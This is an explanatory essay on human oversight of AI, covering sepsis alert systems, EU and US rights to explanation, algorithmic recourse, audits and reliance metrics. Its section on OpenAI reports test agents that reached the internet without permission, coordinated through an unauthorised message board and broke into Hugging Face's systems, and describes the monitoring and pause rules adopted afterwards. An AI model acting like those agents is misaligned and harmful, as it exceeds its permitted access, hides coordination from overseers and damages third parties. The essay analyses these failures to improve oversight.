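Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in giving antibiotics can be fatal. Several hospitals have introduced AI alerts for sepsis, so it is a good case for studying what has to happen between an alert and treatment.

The largest body of evidence concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. A clinician who received an alert had to evaluate the patient and record whether sepsis was likely. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death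 rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours.

Clinicians used the system much more than the history of hospital alarms would suggest. In a companion study, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other flagged patients. The confirmation rate may help explain why clinicians evaluated so many alerts, since staff who find more than a third of them correct have a reason to keep looking.

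The death rates are harder to interpret, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on days when the ward was well staffed, and either could affect survival. Statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that the hospitals recorded. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without the system. Suchi Saria, who helped lead the study, founded a company that sells the technology. A trial that introduced the alerts on randomly chosen wards would be more convincing.

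Duke University Hospital used a system called Sepsis Watch to show patients' risk of sepsis on a tablet. The hospital gave the tablet to its rapid response nurses, who are experienced in caring for people who suddenly get worse, instead of sending alerts straight to emergency doctors. When the system flagged someone, a nurse telephoned the doctor treating that patient.

Elish and Watkins (2020) studied these nurses in *Repairing Innovation*. Before calling a doctor about a score, the nurses looked through the patient's record and tried to judge when the busy doctor could listen. They also found ways to raise the possibility of sepsis without seeming to tell the doctor what to diagnose. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because the nurses were mending the routines and relationships that the new technology had disrupted.

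The nurses gave the warning to someone who could order treatment. They also made it harder to ignore, since a doctor can dismiss a message on a screen more easily than a colleague on the telephone. When a doctor asked why he should worry about a patient, the nurses had a good answer, even though the model couldn't produce a clear explanation of its score. Their answer came from the patient's record, so it gave the doctor a reason to examine the patient but didn't faithfully explain the model's score.

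Elish and Watkins relied on interviews and observation and didn't measure whether more patients survived. Still, a hospital that bought the same software without paying for the nurses' time would have only part of what Duke used. For the surgical ward, the study suggests giving overnight alerts to a small team whose members know the doctors and have the authority to call them.

### The early warnings at OpenAI

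In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Weeks earlier, in late May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed that models had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with others, which wasn't allowed in the tests.

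*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to the message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff fixed the immediate problem and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face began within a week, but OpenAI didn't discover its agents' part in it until an alert on 19 July led to an investigation.

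OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), suggests this was partly a failure of understanding. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp why it mattered. But another team at the company had seen it in May. Giving that team a clearer explanation would have done little good unless the team also had to tell someone who could stop the tests.

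Intentions may also have been a problem. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, concerned about how the company monitored models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. If the employees' account is right, they understood the risk well but lacked the power to act on it, and the executives who could have acted were trying to meet a release date.

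In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since clarified when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI has reported much faster responses since these changes. Before them, 22 days passed between the alert on 27 June and the one that led to a full investigation. Mint's *When AI goes rogue* reports that in August the company said it expected safety teams to receive alerts within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. In September, a model in training reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business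 Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The company believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

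They would have had time, but the replay can't show that they would have used it. An alert had also reached staff on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and they let the evaluation continue. The September incident is better evidence because real people had to respond, but it is a single case, reported by the company itself, and its staff were presumably watching for this kind of problem at the time. The review also started in three minutes, but that doesn't show that staff would stop a run as quickly.

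False alarms could also undermine the 30-minute rule. If only 15% of severe alerts were real, false alarms would repeatedly halt researchers' work, and responders would face pressure to declare alerts false before the time ran out. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing, or at least tracking, how often responders pause a run, how often those pauses are justified, and how often an alert they dismissed was real.

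### Making oversight a job that people can do

Procedures help when something has gone wrong, but overseers spend most of their time watching systems that are working properly. Sterz and colleagues warn that a long period without trouble can produce "learned carelessness". Attending to other tasks is sensible at first, because the system is reliable, but it becomes a habit that leaves the overseer unprepared when the system fails. (This is one way automation bias develops.)

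Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied oversight from the overseer's side in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They held workshops with four small groups of people from psychology and computer science. Participants first checked an AI system's marking of student tests, with 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had needed, and in a second session they built paper models of a better screen.

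Many participants tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that gave their work direction, such as learning where the AI tended to award points wrongly or making sure borderline students got a fair mark. Some also concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That may keep people motivated, but it could leave the worst mistakes uncorrected in the tests they avoid.

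Four needs came out of the participants' discussions: a clear idea of their role and tasks, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. An explanation of the AI's decisions meets only the second.

Faas and colleagues connect the needs to a model of good work known as SMART, which stands for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They use it to derive twelve considerations for designing oversight screens. On the ward, the same model might suggest several changes to the nurse's job:

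- She alternates between watching the screen and caring for patients, so that the work stays stimulating.
- She finds out what happened to each patient she was alerted to, so that her judgement improves.
- She decides the order in which to review alerts that aren't urgent.
- She discusses doubtful cases with colleagues.
- She has no more alerts in a shift than she can properly investigate.

Giving overseers more choice may make them feel more responsible for the result without giving them more influence over it. When Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people adjust a model's forecasts, even a little control made them more satisfied. A hospital could therefore give the nurse a choice that pleases her but has no effect on any patient, which would be another pseudo-option. Sterz and colleagues also mention people who override a system's outputs just to feel needed, so the number of times the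 nurse intervenes is a poor measure of how well she oversees the system.

Holding overseers accountable has mixed effects. Someone who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may leave a bad output alone because she can't think of how to justify changing it. A hospital could avoid this by asking her for a short reason both when she follows an important alert and when she dismisses one, although that adds to her work.

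The workshops show what a few experts wanted after a short session, but they did not test whether the experts' designs would help anyone catch more errors. Twenty minutes is also too short to show much about boredom, which tends to build up over weeks. After making sure that simulations would never delay care for a real patient, the hospital could run a longer test of a new arrangement. It could add simulated patients with known problems to the nurse's screen, some with a correct alert and some with no alert, and compare how many of them she acts on in her first week and in her third month.

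## What can laws and outside institutions change?

Unless a law requires it, nobody outside the hospital can make it run such a test, not even the patients who depend on the result. A loan applicant has a similar difficulty when a bank won't explain why it turned her down. Legislators have responded by giving people affected by AI decisions rights to an explanation and by setting standards for the people who oversee AI systems.

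### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

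The EU's Court of Justice ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The court rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies the score and the lender makes the decision. But Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply if a bank employee seriously weighs the score against other evidence.

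Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the organisation using the system (the deployer) to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This applies even if a human made the decision, as long as they based it on the system's output. However, the right covers only certain high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may add little in practice to the GDPR right. That seems likely for fully automated refusals, but less so where an employee makes the final decision.

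BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right to explanation in Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 requires only that they be "clear and meaningful".

The starting date has also become uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it's unclear how much anyone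 can use it before December 2027.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what a company must tell people under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

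An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the explanation.

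The Court of Justice took a different approach:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula on its own doesn't qualify, and neither does a detailed account of every step.
- A company can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated.
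- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

These requirements address both intelligibility and faithfulness. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, the agency must explain how it reached the real one. But the Court did not require the agency to give her the comparison scores she would have needed to check that explanation.

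The Court's remarks on trade secrets partly make up for this. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria can't apply its general rule against access in such cases. The Court told the authority to balance competing interests rather than audit the explanation, but an official who has seen the formula is much better placed than CK to notice that the explanation is false.

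The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A judge can tell whether an explanation is short and plainly written, but not whether its readers draw the right conclusions. The Court suggested a kind of counterfactual explanation for CK, but most of the people interviewed about Alex's credit limit misread one. Explanations therefore still need to be tested on people, even when the Court has approved of them.

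CK's case also shows how slow a legal remedy can be. She won a final ruling in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her. Most people would give up much sooner in a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used modern AI. The rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either give specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Cohen points out in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* that it isn't enough to say the applicant's score was too low.

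The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a factor, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

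The American rule therefore requires explanations to be faithful but does much less to make them understandable. In the earlier example of two customers, one with no loans and one with four, the lender could apparently give both customers the reason "number of existing loans", which wouldn't tell either one whether to borrow or repay.

Lenders also have some choice in how they select the reasons. Suppose a woman who moved to a new city a year ago applies for a car loan. The lender's model gives her 92 points, and she needs 100. The table shows her points for two of the factors, with made-up averages for two groups of other applicants.

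| Factor | Her points | Average for all applicants | Average for applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 4 | 22 | 12 |
| Card debt | 24 | 28 | 36 |

The commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who barely passed, and to select the factors where she falls furthest short. Her largest shortfall is 18 points on length of residence under the first method and 12 points on card debt under the second. The same applicant, scored by the same model, could therefore receive a different main reason depending on the method. The lender must not omit a principal reason, but the rule doesn't fix how many reasons it must give.

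The duty to give reasons was still in force in late 2026, but the CFPB had withdrawn some of its guidance on AI. In light of a 2022 circular, commentary on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their algorithms well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, and warned that buying a model from someone else was no excuse. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular and a 2023 one on the same duty as withdrawn in May 2025. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents without disputing their contents.

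The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B may matter more to applicants. According to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, they kept the duty to give reasons but removed liability for neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group more than others. The NCLC is a consumer advocacy body and strongly opposes the change. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect in July and that two organisations sued in October to overturn them. For now, an applicant can still learn that her length of residence counted against her. But if that factor mainly excludes people of one national origin, she can't use Regulation B to challenge it without showing that the lender intended to discriminate.

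Colorado is going further. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show people all the data that the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. PYMNTS (2026) adds in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* that the state has adopted rules that also cover those two activities. A right to correct data could have helped Kathryn, the patient whose opioid risk score counted her pet's medicine, but it won't help someone whose data are accurate.

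### When the suggested change is impossible

The data about the car loan applicant are accurate. Suppose each year at the same address adds four points to her score, and every $250 of card debt subtracts one. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She understands this and can check the arithmetic, since two more years would add the eight points she needs. But she can't change when she moved in, and she can't wait two years because she needs the car next month to get to work.

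Researchers call a person's ability to change a model's decision through things she can actually alter algorithmic recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search for it by solving a problem that can be simplified to:

minimise cost(a) such that score(x + a) ≥ pass mark and a is in A(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, a is a set of changes to that data, and A(x) contains only the changes that are possible for her. Limiting a to A(x) keeps the method from suggesting two more years at her address, so the lender could instead tell her to pay off $2,000 of her card debt, which is also worth eight points.

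She may have no recourse. Suppose she has no card debt but an old missed payment, and her score is still 92. She can't pay off debt she doesn't have or undo the missed payment, so a better explanation wouldn't get her the loan. She needs the lender to decide differently, for example by accepting proof that she paid her rent on time in her previous city. The GDPR's right to human intervention could then help her more than its right to an explanation, provided that the reviewer can approve the loan.

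Changes that look possible may also have side effects. In *Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that recourse must account for how one fact causes another. An applicant who follows advice to increase her income might take a better-paid job and lose points because she has just changed employer. The lender might also update its model while she is paying off her debt. Recourse would be more reliable if the lender promised to honour its advice for a fixed period. Neither the Court's ruling nor the American commentary requires such a promise, or requires the suggested change to be possible.

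### What the AI Act requires for overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools;
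- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital couldn't satisfy this by naming a nurse as overseer without giving her the power to act.

These duties cover much of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, but they are weakest on the condition about intentions. A nurse may have formal authority to call the senior doctor and still fear a reprimand, unless the hospital treats protecting her as part of its duty to support her. The provision on automation bias is also modest, because Qazi and colleagues' trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness of the bias doesn't remove it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual,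 but this would probably do less than requiring the nurse to record her own judgement first.

Because of the Omnibus, these duties apply to credit scoring from December 2027. If the ward's alert is a medical device that needs outside approval, the hospital probably has until August 2028. Researchers can't test whether the duties improve oversight until organisations have to follow them.

### Do oversight mandates protect anyone?

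Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubts that requirements like these work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge of checking them. If he is right, an overseer who can't do the job may be worse than none, since without one the agency would have to defend the system itself.

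Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. Green's proposal resembles Anderson's argument that institutions, as well as individual listeners, have to be just.

A weak overseer may also end up taking the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, who later studied Duke's sepsis nurses, compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also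 that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and hadn't designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. He notes that democracies guard against unwise or dishonest officials by limiting their terms, requiring reasons for their decisions and letting courts review them. He proposes similar principles for overseers, who might serve for a limited period, decide in groups and justify their decisions to someone else. The AI Act already takes a similar approach to remote biometric identification by normally requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

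On the ward, Laux's approach might require two nurses to agree before dismissing a severe alert, and another team to review a sample of dismissals every month. The nurses should first judge the alert separately, since independent votes seemed to help more than discussion in Carro and colleagues' experiment. A second nurse costs money, so the hospital would have to reserve the two-nurse rule for the most serious alerts.

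Supporters of human oversight can reply to Green that many of the failures come from badly designed jobs. A nurse with 15 seconds per decision and no power to act is bound to fail, but her failure is little evidence of how she would do with more time and authority. Some evidence supports this reply. Cognitive forcing helped people catch an AI's mistakes, and clinicians evaluated most of the TREWS sepsis alerts. But even with forcing, people missed many mistakes, which is a poor result if those mistakes are fatal.

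The two sides partly agree, because Green would accept oversight that an agency had shown to work. They disagree about what should happen before anyone has shown this. Where mistakes could do serious harm, Green's answer seems better. A hospital that relies on nurses to catch a system's mistakes should therefore run its test with simulated patients before the system goes live.

People who oversee AI systems may need to do more than check recommendations, even if they check them well. A loan officer who used to interview applicants might now only approve or reject what a model recommends. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who only monitor a machine lose the skills they need to take over from it. The loan officer could forget how to judge an application without the model's score. She also sees only the outputs, so she can overrule a refusal but can't decide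 that the bank should stop counting length of residence. She would be a better overseer if she had a say in which factors the model uses and assessed some applications from scratch.

### Outsiders who can act when insiders don't

Appeal bodies can correct a decision even if the organisation refuses to explain it, but they are less good at correcting the system behind it. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which was automated but didn't use machine learning, averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and used the result to claim that they had been overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes how a tribunal repeatedly ruled in 2017 that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against these rulings, which the tribunal didn't publish, and continued the scheme until late 2019. It later agreed to refund payments on about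 470,000 debts.

People who appealed their debts had a remedy, but others with the same kind of false debt couldn't learn from their cases. An appeal body would be more useful if it published its rulings and had to report repeated errors to someone with the power to suspend the system.

An auditor can look for such patterns without waiting for complaints. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, but the count shows that an audit requirement can produce very few published audits. The EU's AI Act relies less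 on outsiders, since it lets the providers of most systems it lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, assess their own compliance.

Auditors also need enough access to a system to find its problems. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a system questions and read its answers will miss problems they could find with access to its inner workings and documentation. This matters especially for faithfulness, because a false explanation may look good to someone who sees only the outputs.

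Embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company but remain independent of it. They could see warnings as they arise, whereas outside investigators usually start work after the damage is done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of OpenAI's agents in August 2026, more than a month after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

By autumn 2026, embedded evaluators at the largest AI companies were mostly promised but not yet in place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and committed his company to accepting them. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes external auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

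Whether these arrangements help will depend on their details. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have connected the warnings that separate teams had seen. But if the evaluator could only advise, the executives could still have let the tests go ahead. An evaluator would need the right to see internal alerts and to report, without the company's permission, to a regulator or board with the authority to stop the run.

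## How is the remedy matched to the failure?

A regulator can order a hospital to improve its alerts, but this will achieve little unless somebody finds out which part of the process is failing. If nurses never see the alert, coining a word for an unnamed pattern won't help them. Nor will a louder alarm help if they have no authority to order a blood test.

### Six questions in order

The hospital can look for the cause by asking six questions, each with its own test.

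| Question | Test | Class of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation true? | Change the stated reason in a patient's record and see whether the score changes | Repair the model or the method that explains it |
| Did the nurse notice it? | Send simulated alerts and record which ones anyone opens | Fewer alerts, a clearer signal or a phone call |
| Does she have the concepts? | Ask her which past patients fit the pattern | Teaching from cases, a new word or a plain description |
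| Did she read it correctly? | Ask scope questions, some of which the explanation can't answer | A statement of what the explanation covers, plus one that answers her question |
| Did she give it the right weight? | Record her decision before and after the advice, when the system is right and when it is wrong | Evidence she can check quickly, or training on where the system fails |
| Did she have the power and a reason to act? | Tell her outright that a simulated patient has sepsis, and time the treatment | Authority, instructions, staff or protection from blame |

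The order matters because an early failure can look like a later one. The nurse dismissed a correct alert because it gave rapid breathing as the reason and she found normal breathing. Someone who tested only how she weighed advice would record underreliance and try to make her trust a false explanation. Checking faithfulness first, as Bove and colleagues advise, avoids this mistake.

The last test doesn't involve an explanation, so a hospital could reasonably run it early. If a nurse who knows for certain that a patient has sepsis still needs three hours to get him antibiotics, changing the alert won't shorten the delay.

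Some nurses will have the power and a reason to act and still get the action wrong. Cranor borrows the psychologist James Reason's distinction between mistakes, lapses and slips. A nurse makes a mistake if she gives fluids and waits when the patient needs antibiotics. She has a lapse if she means to ring the doctor but goes to another bedside and forgets. She makes a slip if she orders the blood test for the wrong patient. A clear instruction helps with mistakes, a reminder with lapses, and a better screen layout with slips.

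Cranor would first ask whether the task needs a person. In her process, designers list the points where a system relies on people, automate what software can do better, look for likely failures in the remaining tasks, and support the people who do them. For example, early anti-virus programs asked users what to do about every virus, while later ones quarantined infected files by default. She recommends repeating the process, because an imperfect automatic method that designers rejected at first may look better once they know how often people fail.

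### Where a thousand correct alerts go

Finding a failure doesn't show that it is the one most worth fixing. Suppose the ward's system raises 1,000 correct alerts in a year, and the hospital measures how many get through each stage. (The numbers are invented, and "understood" covers both having the concepts and reading the alert correctly.)

| Stage | Share that get through | Alerts left |
|---|---|---|
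| Noticed | 90% | 900 |
| Understood | 70% | 630 |
| Believed | 80% | 504 |
| Acted on | 40% | about 202 |

If better explanations raised understanding from 70% to 90%, about 259 alerts would lead to action, and even perfect understanding would bring the total to only 288. If new rules raised the last rate from 40% to 80%, about 403 alerts would lead to action.

A remedy's effect on the final total depends on how far it can raise a stage's success rate in proportion to the starting rate. The number of alerts lost at that stage is a poor guide to this effect. Nurses fail to understand 270 alerts, but if they understood all 270, they would act on only about 86 of them, because they would disbelieve some and be unable to act on most of the rest. Raising a stage's rate from 70% to 90% multiplies the final total by about 1.3, while raising it from 40% to 80% doubles the total.

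This arithmetic holds only if a remedy at one stage doesn't change the rates at the others, and it may well change them. The alerts that nurses misunderstand may be the strangest ones, which may also be the hardest for them to believe. Or the doctors on call may only have time for 200 of these patients a year, in which case better understanding would add almost nothing. The hospital should therefore measure every stage again after it changes one.

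### What the same remedies do to false alerts

The system also raises false alerts, and acting on those can hurt people. Suppose it raises 1,000 false alerts in the same year, and that acting on an alert means starting strong antibiotics. Nurses notice and understand false alerts as often as correct ones, but believe only 40% of them. They then act on about 101 of the 1,000.

Now the hospital runs a campaign to make nurses trust the system. They then believe 95% of correct alerts, up from 80%, and 70% of false ones, up from 40%. The table compares the campaign with other remedies, including training nurses to tell correct alerts from false ones, after which they believe 90% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones.

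| Remedy | Correct alerts acted on | False alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 101 |
| Better understanding | 259 | 130 |
| More power to act | 403 | 202 |
| More trust in every alert | 239 | 176 |
| Better judgement of alerts | 227 | 50 |

The trust campaign gets 38 more infected patients treated but also gives 76 more patients antibiotics they don't need. It is worthwhile only if treating an infection does more than twice as much good as an unnecessary course does harm. On a ward where only 15% of alerts are correct, false alerts would outnumber correct ones by more than five to one, and the same campaign would lead to over 400 more unnecessary courses.

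Giving nurses more power to act also doubles the number of harmful actions. It is still a much better trade-off than the campaign, because it adds two correct treatments for each unnecessary one. Better judgement is the only remedy in the table that reduces the harm, though it adds just 25 correct treatments.

### Wrong rate or wrong cases

The trust campaign changed how often nurses followed the system, while the training changed which alerts they followed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to measure how much each problem costs. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when it disagrees with her own judgement. They then compare four scores:

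- R₀, the baseline, is the better of two simple policies, always following the person's own judgement or always following the AI.
- R, the benchmark, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both opinions, and each time picks the one more likely to be right.
- Rᵐ is the best score this ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
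- B is the real person's score.

The two losses are:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ gives its share of the largest possible gain from combining the two opinions.

Suppose two nurses, Ana and Beth, each disagree with the system about the same 100 patients. The system is right for 30% of the 40 patients who take drugs that slow the heart and for 80% of the other 60. The nurses are right whenever the system is wrong, and each correct decision scores one point.

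| Policy | Follows the system: ordinary patients | Follows the system: heart-drug patients | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the system | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 |
| Always follow the system | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 |
| Ana | 40 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 64 |
| Beth | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 64 |

The baseline is 60 and the benchmark is 76, so combining the two opinions could gain 16 points. Ana and Beth each gain four of those points and miss the other 12. Ana follows the system only 40% of the time, when 60% would be best, but she always follows it for the right kind of patient. Nobody who followed it that rarely could score more than 64, so her reliance loss is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%, and her discrimination loss is zero. Beth follows the system 60% of the time, the best rate, but 12 of the patients she follows it for are on heart drugs,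 so her discrimination loss is 75% and her reliance loss is zero.

Ana underestimates how often the system is right, so the hospital could show her the system's record. Beth relies on the system at the right rate but for the wrong patients, so she needs the rule about heart drugs. A general message to trust the system more or less would not help her choose the right patients.

This distinction changed the diagnosis when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and others had suspected that the explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, so merely lowering their trust would have been a poor remedy.

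Remedies don't always reduce the loss they seem designed to reduce. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, people who were told the AI's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlighted words instead, but a smaller discrimination loss, although accuracy information might have been expected to correct their rate of reliance. In an experiment by Fogliato and others on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making Beth record her own judgement first might therefore not help her much. A hospital can use the two losses to choose a remedy to try, but it then has to measure both again.

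In the hotel-review experiment, neither remedy is worth much, because the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their opinions. When R is barely above R₀, an organisation would do better to use the AI or the person alone, whichever is more accurate, unless it has another reason for keeping a person involved.

Unlike the switching and resistance rates, this framework doesn't penalise a sensible choice that turned out to be wrong. But it is harder to apply, because researchers have to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do. If every case in the data is different, that estimate can be higher than anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper limit from the raw data and a lower limit from groups of similar cases. The framework also assumes a choice between two opinions, so it doesn't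 suit decisions such as the size of a dose, where a nurse might settle on a number in between. And it doesn't separate people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves, who need different training.

### Has the listener already used the information?

If Beth needs help telling good alerts from bad, the next problem is what to show her. An alert that cites rapid breathing adds little if she counts every patient's breaths anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what a piece of information V would add to a person's existing decisions D:

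added value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

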